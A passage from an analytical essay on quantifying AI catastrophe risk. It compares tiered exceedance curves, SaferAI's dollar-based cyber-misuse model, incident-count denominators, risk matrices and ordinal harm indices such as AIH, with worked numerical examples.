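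Forecasts that use a stricter definition of catastrophe are far lower. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths and produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. The stricter definition alone could explain the difference. If frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths, a rate of 0.048 a year for a million deaths becomes 0.00006 a year for 800 million, or a 0.03 percent chance over five years.

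The forecasters were also different people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried. They say their results match those of forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. This is a loose match, because a tenfold error would turn one catastrophe in 21 years into one in 230 years.

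MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, argues that most risk frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. This is clearly right if the catastrophe kills a million people, because a 10 percent chance over five years is about one event in 47 years, and the British limit for an event that kills just 50 people is one in 5,000 years.

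It is less clear for a loss of $100 billion, which is in the same tier but far less severe. The study cites two frameworks from US agencies that manage dams, and a limit for one dam can't be applied directly to a worldwide technology.

### A method that keeps the dollars

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published a method in December 2025 that measures harm from cyberattacks in dollars. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explain the method. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of attack. For each kind, they multiply four factors:

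expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Small increases in several factors can multiply into a large increase in expected damage. If 100 criminal groups each make 5 attempts a year, 2 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs $3 million, the expected damage is $30 million a year. If AI raises the four factors to 120 groups, 6 attempts, 3 percent and $4 million, the expected damage rises to about $86 million a year.

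SaferAI starts with attackers who use little or no AI, and estimates the four factors from past attacks and security reports. It then asks experts how the factors would change with AI of a given ability, defined by the hardest task the AI can solve in a set of hacking tests. For example, an expert might estimate how likely a criminal group is to develop a particular piece of malware with the help of a model at that level. Each expert gives a best guess, a low value, a high value and a degree of confidence. A computer then draws values from these ranges many times and calculates the damage for each draw.

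Because the process takes a lot of expert time, nine cybersecurity experts covered only one of the nine scenarios, and language models simulating experts produced estimates at a larger scale. The models' probability estimates were close to the humans', but the models often predicted smaller increases in quantities such as the number of attackers. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available at the time raised the expected damage. The cyber report advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

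The method's simulation varies only the experts' estimates, not the chance variation in damage from year to year. Its results, such as "a 10 percent chance of more than $1 billion in yearly damage", therefore aren't equivalent to points on an insurer's exceedance curve, though they look similar. Suppose every expert is certain that an attack costing $10 billion has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. The expected damage is $100 million a year, and because no expert is unsure about it, the simulation would show no chance of more than $1 billion in damage, while an insurer's curve would show a 1 percent chance.

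Murray, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the total when a few huge events make up most of it, and recommend modelling those events separately. A tier curve avoids this problem because it counts the largest events in their own tier.

The two outputs therefore suit different decisions by a regulator.

| Decision | Frequency of each tier | Expected dollar damage |
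|---|---|---|
| Whether the worst events are rare enough to allow | Possible, once the regulator sets a limit for the top tier | Not possible, because one huge loss and many small ones can have the same expected damage |
| Whether a safeguard is worth its cost | Not possible without a value for each tier | Possible if the harm is financial |
| Whether a new model makes cyberattacks more costly | Possible only if more attacks reach some tier | Possible, even for small increases |
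| Whether to restrict a model that threatens lives or elections | Possible, if the tiers have anchors for those harms | Not possible without pricing them |

For example, a $20 million safeguard would be worth buying if it lowered expected cyber damage from $86 million to $50 million a year. A tier curve might show that serious attacks had become a third less frequent, but not whether that reduction was worth $20 million.

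SaferAI's method measures harm in a unit that depends on the risk, and it uses dollars for cyberattacks. If the modellers replaced the damage per attack with the probability of reaching each tier, they would have the four-step method. Murray, Barrett and colleagues believe their approach also suits biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. They do not claim that it works for gradual harms such as job losses.

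### Incident counts without a denominator

Both methods need yearly rates, and critics object that AI incident counts cannot provide them. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that if reported harms double in a year, AI may have become more dangerous, people may have used it twice as much, or they may have become better at detecting and reporting its failures. To find out, an analyst must divide the number of harms by the number of opportunities for harm, which nobody knows for most uses of AI.

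Self-driving cars are the main exception, because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven. In healthcare, Santoro suggests three possible denominators: AI model outputs, decisions that clinicians make with AI advice, and patient visits with an AI system running. The choice can greatly change the rate. If a hospital had 10 injuries in 1,000 visits that involved 5,000 AI-assisted decisions and 200,000 model outputs, the rate would be 1 percent per visit, 0.2 percent per decision or 0.005 percent per output. To show that AI caused the injuries, researchers would also have to compare these patients with patients treated without it.

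In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to construct denominators for the rates of two kinds of incident. For self-driving cars, they used the mileage that companies must report in California. For deepfakes, they used the number of people who had starred, or bookmarked, eight popular deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, giving older stars less weight. This is a weak measure of use, because someone who makes deepfakes with a commercial app may never visit GitHub.

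They conclude that current reporting cannot support exact estimates of likelihood. They propose instead that experts assign each type of incident to one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", as health officials do for epidemics. A phase can help a government decide when to act, but it cannot go into the formula for F(k), because a type of incident in rapid expansion could produce ten incidents a year or ten thousand.

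The lack of a denominator matters less for an exceedance curve than for a safety comparison. The curve requires the number of events a year, and hurricane modellers count storms without dividing them by anything. Forecasting requires a denominator when conditions change. Suppose serious AI failures rise from 20 to 40 a year while use quadruples. The risk per use has halved, even though society suffers twice as many failures. If use then doubles and the risk per use stays the same, the forecast for the following year is 80 failures.

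Missing reports are a more serious problem because they lower the yearly count. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that under-reporting is so common that a database probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, even if it counts some incidents too often. A lower bound can show that AI has exceeded a frequency limit, but not that it has stayed within one. Analysts must remove near misses before using the count this way, since the AI Incident Database counts them as incidents.

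Nobody has recorded a top-tier AI incident, one that killed a million people, in the roughly four years since the release of ChatGPT. Even if the risk had been constant, four years without such an event would rule out only rates above about 0.75 a year, at 95 percent confidence. The record is therefore consistent with the Delphi experts' estimate of 0.048 a year, and also with a rate a thousand times lower.

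Better reporting could improve estimates for the lower tiers within a few years, but rates for the top tier will have to come from scenarios and expert judgement. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, caution that estimates for rare or new catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions, and recommend using several criteria together where a single measure is hard to quantify. A regulator could follow that advice by capping the estimated frequency of tier 5 events and keeping capability thresholds as a backstop in case the estimate is wrong.

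## What an ordinal scale cannot do

A tier curve can show a regulator whether the worst events are rare enough to allow. But knowing which tier is worse isn't enough for the many other decisions that trade one tier against another, or harm against money. Saeri and colleagues cite the international risk-management standard ISO 31000, which advises organisations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood, then divide their efforts in proportion to expected harm. Both steps require multiplying frequency by severity, so severity has to be a quantity.

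### Expected loss, premiums and cost tests

The invented example in the previous section had 0.10 events a year in tier 4 and 0.02 in tier 5. If *s*₄ and *s*₅ are the average losses from an event in each tier, the expected yearly loss from these two tiers is:

0.10 × s₄ + 0.02 × s₅

A purely ordinal scale shows only that *s*₅ is larger than *s*₄, not by how much. If the losses at levels 4 and 5 are $1 billion and $2 billion, the expected loss is $140 million a year. If they are $1 billion and $100 billion, it is $2.1 billion. Both pairs fit the scale, but an insurer would need to charge 15 times as much for the second.

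A cost-benefit test has the same problem. In that example, halving the rate at which widely used AI systems fail prevents 0.045 tier 4 events and 0.005 tier 5 events a year. That reduction is worth $55 million a year with the first pair of losses and $545 million with the second. A safeguard that costs $200 million a year would therefore fail the test with the first pair and pass easily with the second.

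Insurers can avoid part of the problem because they cap what they pay. Suppose a policy covers losses up to $100 million per event, and tier 4 starts at $100 million. The insurer pays the full $100 million for every event in tier 4 or 5, so at 0.12 such events a year, it pays an average of $12 million a year. It still needs a loss estimate for the lower tiers, and the tiers have to measure the policyholder's losses instead of society's. A contract that pays a fixed sum per tier requires no loss estimate, but it has the same basis risk as Jamaica's hurricane bond.

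### Adding events together

A tier curve can replace an insurer's occurrence curve but not the aggregate curve, because tiers cannot be added up into a yearly total.

Even when a scale defines its levels by numerical ranges, an analyst who knows only the level of each event in a year may not be able to tell which level the year's total belongs in. On MIT's scale, Level 3 for physical harm covers 1 to 99 deaths. Two Level 3 events could kill 10 people each, for a total of 20, which is still Level 3, or 60 people each, for a total of 120, which would be Level 4.

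Rating incidents separately can hide the total harm from many small ones. A million frauds of $5,000 each cost $5 billion, which would count as severe on MIT's scale if it were one event. Rated separately, each fraud is negligible, so none appears on the part of the curve that regulators watch.

### Changes inside a tier

A tier curve also misses some very large improvements. Suppose better emergency planning would reduce the death toll of an AI-assisted pandemic from 400 million to 4 million. Both tolls are Level 5 on the Harm Severity Levels, the six-level scale of Wisakanto and colleagues, so the curve would not move. But reducing the toll of another disaster from 41,000 to 39,000 would lower it from Level 4 to Level 3, and the curve would show an improvement.

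A developer that had to meet a target for Level 4 events would have a reason to work on disasters just above the threshold, where a small reduction in harm would move them to a lower level, and to neglect those far above it. The same problem occurs in the top tier, where a disaster that would otherwise kill everyone would stay at Level 6 even if a safeguard let 7 billion people survive.

Narrower tiers would help, but they require more precise estimates. An expert who can say that a pandemic would kill "millions" may be unable to choose between 4 million and 40 million.

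### Averages depend on the labels

Risks with the same average severity can differ in their chance of causing a catastrophe. In Saeri and colleagues' expert survey of 24 risks, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics both have a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5. But the experts gave the first a 21.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and the second a 16.6 percent chance. Saeri and colleagues list competitive dynamics second by mean severity, but among their five highest-ranked risks it is fourth by chance of catastrophe.

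The means can match because averaging counts every step between levels as equal. Moving 4.9 percentage points of probability from Level 5 to Level 4 lowers the mean by 0.049, and moving 4.9 points from Level 1 to Level 2 raises it by the same amount, so the two changes cancel out. On MIT's scale for financial loss, the first change replaces a loss of at least $100 billion with one of at most $10 billion, a saving of at least $90 billion. The second adds at most $1 million to the loss.

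Different labels break the tie, and they can break it either way.

| Labels for the five levels | Mean for dangerous capabilities | Mean for competitive dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.49 | 3.49 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 4.57 | 4.32 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 4.5 | 3.38 | 3.41 |

The chances of catastrophe stay the same whatever the labels, so they are a safer basis for comparison.

One remedy is to choose unequal weights openly. Abraham and colleagues did this for 75 incidents involving self-driving vehicles and driver-assistance systems between 2014 and 2025. They weighted each incident by severity, an idea they borrowed from KABCO, a scale US police use for crash injuries.

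| Severity | Weight | Incidents | Contribution to the weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | 33 | 33 |
| Minor | 3 | 39 | 117 |
| Substantial | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Severe | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The number of incidents per month showed no clear trend (*p* = 0.775). The weighted total rose, but the rise was not significant at the usual 5 percent level (*p* = 0.078). Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that incidents may be getting more serious, though not more frequent.

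That evidence is weak, partly because the result depends on the weights. Minor incidents make up 65 percent of the weighted total. If the first three classes had weights of 1, 2 and 100, the three substantial incidents would make up 73 percent, and the trend would depend mostly on when they happened.

The ratings are a bigger problem. They came from a field for national-security impact, and raters did not class known fatal crashes as severe, including a 2016 crash involving Tesla's Autopilot and a 2018 crash involving an Uber test car. Neither is among the three incidents rated substantial, which include allegations that Tesla misrepresented its software. Giving both fatal crashes a weight of 50 would raise the weighted total by more than half. Both happened in the first half of the period, so the correction would also lower the trend. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge the missing fatalities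 and recommend a validated injury scale for future reports.

### When two curves cross

The order of the tiers is sometimes enough to compare two policies, without assigning severity values. If one policy leads to fewer events than another at tier 1 or above, at tier 2 or above, and so on up to the top tier, anyone who accepts the order of the tiers should prefer it. Economists call this *first-order stochastic dominance*.

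To see why, let *sₖ* be the severity of an event in tier *k*, with s₀ = 0. The expected harm per year can be written in two ways:

Σ fₖsₖ = Σ F(k) × (sₖ − sₖ₋₁)

The left side multiplies each tier's frequency by its severity. The right side builds up each event's severity one step at a time, so a tier 3 event contributes the steps from 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 3. No step can be negative, because higher tiers are worse, so lowering every F(k) must lower the total, whatever the size of the steps.

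The test fails if the curves cross. Suppose two policies lead to the same number of events below tier 4 but differ above it.

| Policy | Events a year at tier 4 or above | Events a year in tier 4 only | Events a year in tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Suppose the expected number of tier 4 events is 0.09 under policy A and 0.03 under policy B, and the expected number of tier 5 events is 0.01 under A and 0.02 under B. A has twice as many events at tier 4 or above, but half as many at tier 5. If a tier 5 event is *r* times as bad as a tier 4 event, the expected harm, in units of one tier 4 event, is 0.09 + 0.01*r* under A and 0.03 + 0.02*r* under B. A is better if *r* is more than 6, and B is better if it is less. An ordinal scale ranks tier 5 above tier 4 but doesn't give *r*, so it can't show which policy is better.

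The better policy therefore depends on the spacing of the tiers. A would be better if each tier were ten times as severe as the one below, the step the IAEA gives for INES levels, while B would be better if the factor were 2.7, the value fitted to the costs of nuclear accidents.

Numerical anchors may not establish how much worse one level is than another either. On the Harm Severity Levels, a Level 5 event can kill barely more people than a Level 4 event or 12,500 times as many. Level 5 starts at 88 times the death toll of Level 4, so the ratio of deaths between two such events is probably above 6, but the anchors do not guarantee it.

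Even so, the regulator's question is easier than an insurer's. The regulator only has to judge whether a tier 5 event is more or less than six times as bad as a tier 4 event, and people who disagree about the exact ratio may still agree on that. The bigger difficulty is that the choice depends on a difference of 0.01 tier 5 events a year, and estimates for the top tier can easily be wrong by more than that.

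### Risk matrices

Many organisations avoid these calculations by using a risk matrix, a table that combines a likelihood class and a severity class into one rating. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share (for example, less than 10 percent) of randomly chosen pairs of risks. A matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. Cox also concluded that the ratings are not a sound basis for dividing up a safety budget.

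His most serious finding is that a matrix can be worse than choosing at random when the likelihood of risks falls as their severity rises. For example, a simple matrix might score likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and split each at 0.5. A risk is "low" if both scores are below 0.5 and "medium" if only one is. A risk with a likelihood of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 is therefore medium, while one that scores 0.4 on both is low. But the expected harm is 0.065 for the first and 0.16 for the second, so the ratings are in the wrong order. This inverse relationship between likelihood and severity is normal in catastrophe modelling, because large disasters are usually rarer than small ones.

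Wisakanto and colleagues use a much finer matrix for AI. It combines their six severity levels with nine likelihood levels, most of which cover a tenfold range of probability, and gives each combination a risk level from 0 to 9. Because the levels have numerical anchors, readers can test the matrix by multiplying probabilities by death tolls.

A nearly certain risk of just under 20 deaths has almost 20 expected deaths and a risk level of 4, while a 1 percent chance of 20 deaths has only 0.2 expected deaths but a risk level of 5. We repeat this calculation at the limits of every combination of probability and death toll to get the full range of expected deaths for each risk level, assuming that no event can kill more than 8 billion people.

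| Risk level | Fewest expected deaths | Most expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01 | 350 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 5,000 |
| 6 | 5 | 500,000 |
| 7 | 70 | 5 million |
| 8 | 4,000 | 80 million |
| 9 | 350,000 | 8 billion |

The ranges overlap so much that a level 6 risk can have more expected deaths than a level 9 risk. For example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing almost 500 million people is level 6 and has nearly 500,000 expected deaths, while a 10 percent chance of killing 3.5 million people is level 9 and has 350,000.

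A matrix does not have to rank risks by expected deaths. Regulators may treat one large disaster as worse than many small accidents with the same total toll, as the Dutch limits do. But that preference cannot justify the reversal between levels 6 and 9, because the lower-rated risk has both the higher expected toll and the larger disaster.

The matrix does better with typical risks than with these extreme cases. If every risk were at the logarithmic midpoint of its likelihood and severity bands, the largest reversal would be about eightfold, between a level 6 risk with about 13,000 expected deaths and a level 7 risk with about 1,700. The matrix is therefore good enough for a rough first sort, but not for choosing between two risks with similar ratings.

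The likelihood levels also have a gap between Level 1, which ends at 1 in 100 million, and Level 0, which starts at 1 in a trillion. A one-in-a-billion chance of human extinction, or about 8 expected deaths, falls in neither level. An assessor would give it a risk level of 6 if they rounded the likelihood up and 0 if they rounded it down.

The period an assessment covers can also change the rating. Assessors may choose a period such as one year or five. A disaster with a steady 5 percent chance each year has about a 23 percent chance over five years, which moves it up one likelihood level. If it would kill 1,000 people, its risk level rises from 6 to 7, although the danger is the same. Ratings can therefore be compared only when the assessments cover the same period.

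Wisakanto and colleagues' report card summarises an AI system by the highest risk level of any scenario. They chose the maximum because, unlike an average, it keeps minor risks from diluting serious ones, but it ignores how many serious risks there are. Suppose system X has one scenario, a 10 percent chance of 700 deaths, while system Y has fifty separate scenarios, each with a 0.5 percent chance of 100,000 deaths. Y has 25,000 expected deaths to X's 70, yet its risk level is 6 and X's is 7.

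Wisakanto and colleagues recognise that summarising a whole system in one number loses important information. Their workbook also produces a table that counts the scenarios for each combination of severity and likelihood, and they recommend reading it alongside the report card. A catastrophe modeller should start from that table, after checking that the scenarios don't overlap.

### Bounds on expected harm

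If tiers have numerical limits, an analyst can calculate a range for expected harm. Let *aₖ* be the lowest death toll in tier *k* and *bₖ* the highest. Then:

Σ fₖaₖ ≤ expected deaths a year ≤ Σ fₖbₖ

Suppose that Level 3 events on the Harm Severity Levels, which kill 700 to 40,000 people, happen on average once every 100 years, and Level 4 events, which kill 40,000 to 3.5 million, happen on average once every 1,000 years.

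| Level | Events a year | Fewest expected deaths a year | Most expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 7 | 400 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 40 | 3,500 |
| Total | 0.011 | 47 | 3,900 |

The highest figure is 83 times the lowest, but the range is still useful. At $10 million per death, it runs from $470 million to $39 billion a year. A safeguard that prevented all of these events would be worth buying at $200 million a year and too expensive at $100 billion, whatever the true figure is. At $5 billion a year, whether it was worth buying would depend on where the events' death tolls fell within their levels.

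We can calculate a single estimate if we assume how events are spread within each level. If they were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that a Level 4 event was as likely to kill 40,000 to 80,000 people as 400,000 to 800,000, the expected toll would be about 870 deaths a year. The figure would be lower if smaller disasters were more common than larger ones, as they usually are. Someone who rejects the assumption can still use the bounds.

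Choosing between two safeguards can be harder than testing one. A safeguard that prevented all Level 4 events would save 40 to 3,500 lives a year, and one that prevented all Level 3 events would save 7 to 400. The first looks better, but it may not be, because the ranges overlap.

The top tier can outweigh all the others in expected losses. If Level 6 events, which kill at least 500 million people, happen once in 10,000 years, they add between 50,000 and 800,000 expected deaths a year. Even the lower figure is more than 12 times the highest total for Levels 3 and 4. The world's population limits the number of deaths, but MIT's top tier for financial loss has no upper limit, so its frequency gives a minimum expected loss but no maximum.

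These bounds also require each event's level to come from its death toll. Under the rule that an event takes the highest level it reaches on any type of harm, a cyberattack that did $8 billion in damage and killed nobody would be Level 3. The upper bound on deaths would still hold, because an event with more than 40,000 deaths would be at a higher level. But the lower bound would fall from 47 to zero, because all the events might have been rated on damage alone. Keeping a separate curve for each type of harm avoids this.

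Tiers defined only in words have no numerical bounds. An analyst can estimate how often a "systemic" harm to democracy might happen, but cannot convert that frequency into an expected amount of harm.

### Indices that use only the order

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) propose an index, AIH, that summarises AI harms using only the order of severity levels, without assuming any distances between them. They argue that precise severity scores for AI incidents are often arbitrary, since curators can give the same incident different ratings. In their data, from a public collection of AI incidents and controversies, political and physical harms scored highest, and they conclude that these need the most urgent attention. They report that the ranking of harms stayed stable when they changed the size of the dataset or added errors to the ratings.

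Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, applied AIH to 1,498 incidents in MIT's tracker, whose ratings run from 0 to 5 in this dataset. The calculation for one type of harm has three steps:

1. Find the share of incidents at or below each rating.
2. Plot these shares on the horizontal axis against the rank of each rating, divided by six because there are six possible ratings.
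3. Join the points and measure the area under the line.

Joining the points with straight lines makes this area equal to (average rating + 0.5) / 6. Malicious content scored highest for direct harm at 0.3588, which corresponds to an average rating of 1.65. Environmental harm scored lowest at 0.2499, or an average of 1.00. Vei and colleagues confirm the link to averages, noting that AIH is a linear transformation of the Criticality Index, an older cybersecurity measure that averages ranks.

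AIH is therefore an average of ranks, so changing the labels to 1, 10 and 100 would not affect it. In that respect it is better than the mean severity in the expert survey. But it still treats every step between neighbouring levels as equal, so the result depends on where the scale's designers set the boundaries.

Suppose half the incidents of one type are at Level 1 and half at Level 5, while all those of another type are at Level 3. Both types have an average rank of 3. The scale's designers could give either type the higher average by splitting one level in two, even though no incident would become more or less harmful. If they split Level 4, Level 5 becomes the sixth rank, and the first type averages 3.5 while the second stays at 3. If they split Level 2 instead, the first type still averages 3.5, but the second rises to 4.

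The index also gives little weight to the rare events that matter most in a catastrophe model. In MIT's data, 10 of the 1,498 incidents have the top rating for direct financial loss. Moving all ten down to Level 1 would lower the AIH score for financial harm only from 0.3063 to about 0.302. By MIT's published anchors, those ten incidents would have cost at least $1 trillion in total. That is hard to believe and suggests that some of the ratings are wrong, but correcting them would barely change the index.

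Giudici and colleagues also wanted to combine the three kinds of rating each incident has in the tracker: direct harm, indirect harm, and harm the rater infers from the description. They adapted a tool economists use to study inequality. A *Lorenz curve* shows how much of a country's income goes to the poorest tenth of its people, the poorest fifth and so on, and the *Gini index* summarises how unequal the shares are.

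A *Lorenz zonoid* extends this to several quantities at once. For a set of observations, the analyst takes every possible group and calculates its share of the observations and of each total. These shares are the coordinates of a point. In one example, five observations have two values each, and the totals are 19 and 29. The group containing (1, 4) and (2, 3) has two-fifths of the observations, 3/19 of the first total and 7/29 of the second. Five observations form 32 possible groups, counting the empty one, and the zonoid is the smallest convex shape that contains all 32 points. If every observation were the same, the points would lie on a straight line, and the shape bulges more as the observations become more unequal.

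For AI harms, each of the five severity levels is an observation with three values, which are the numbers of direct, indirect and inferred ratings at that level. Giudici and colleagues calculated two Gini indices from these counts. The table compares one of them, which is based on the distances between observations, with the average ratings implied by AIH.

| Type of harm | AIH, direct harm | Average rating implied by AIH | Distance-based Gini index |
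|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.3588 | 1.65 | 0.3592 |
| Civil rights | 0.3162 | 1.40 | 0.3701 |
| Financial | 0.3063 | 1.34 | 0.3909 |
| Physical | 0.2730 | 1.14 | 0.4377 |
| Infrastructure | 0.2514 | 1.01 | 0.4592 |
| Environmental | 0.2499 | 1.00 | 0.4612 |

The two measures rank these harms in opposite orders. Across all ten types in the study, the reversal is exact except for financial harm and differential treatment. Environmental harm has the highest Gini index because almost all of its ratings are at one level, and its AIH score shows that this is Level 1. If every incident had the same rating for all three kinds of harm, the index would be 0.4619, slightly above the 0.4612 for environmental harm. Malicious content has the lowest index because more of its incidents reach higher levels.

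The Gini index would be just as high if all the incidents were at Level 5. It measures how unevenly the incidents are spread over the levels but doesn't take into account which levels are worse, so it uses less information than an ordinal scale provides. Giudici and colleagues caution that a high value doesn't by itself mean that a type of harm is more severe or more common, and they recommend using the index alongside AIH and other evidence. But they suggest that the types with the highest values may deserve closer examination when setting priorities. In this dataset, that would mean examining environmental damage first, though AI incidents have hardly ever caused it.

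AIH also does not give a stable list of priorities. Physical harm ranked near the top in the earlier study but seventh of ten for direct harm in MIT's data. The two databases collect and classify incidents differently, so the results need not agree, but a regulator's priorities would depend on which database they used.

Both indices use the share of incidents at each level, so neither measures how often harmful events happen. If the number of incidents at every level doubled, the exceedance frequency of every tier would double, but AIH and the distance-based Gini index would stay the same.
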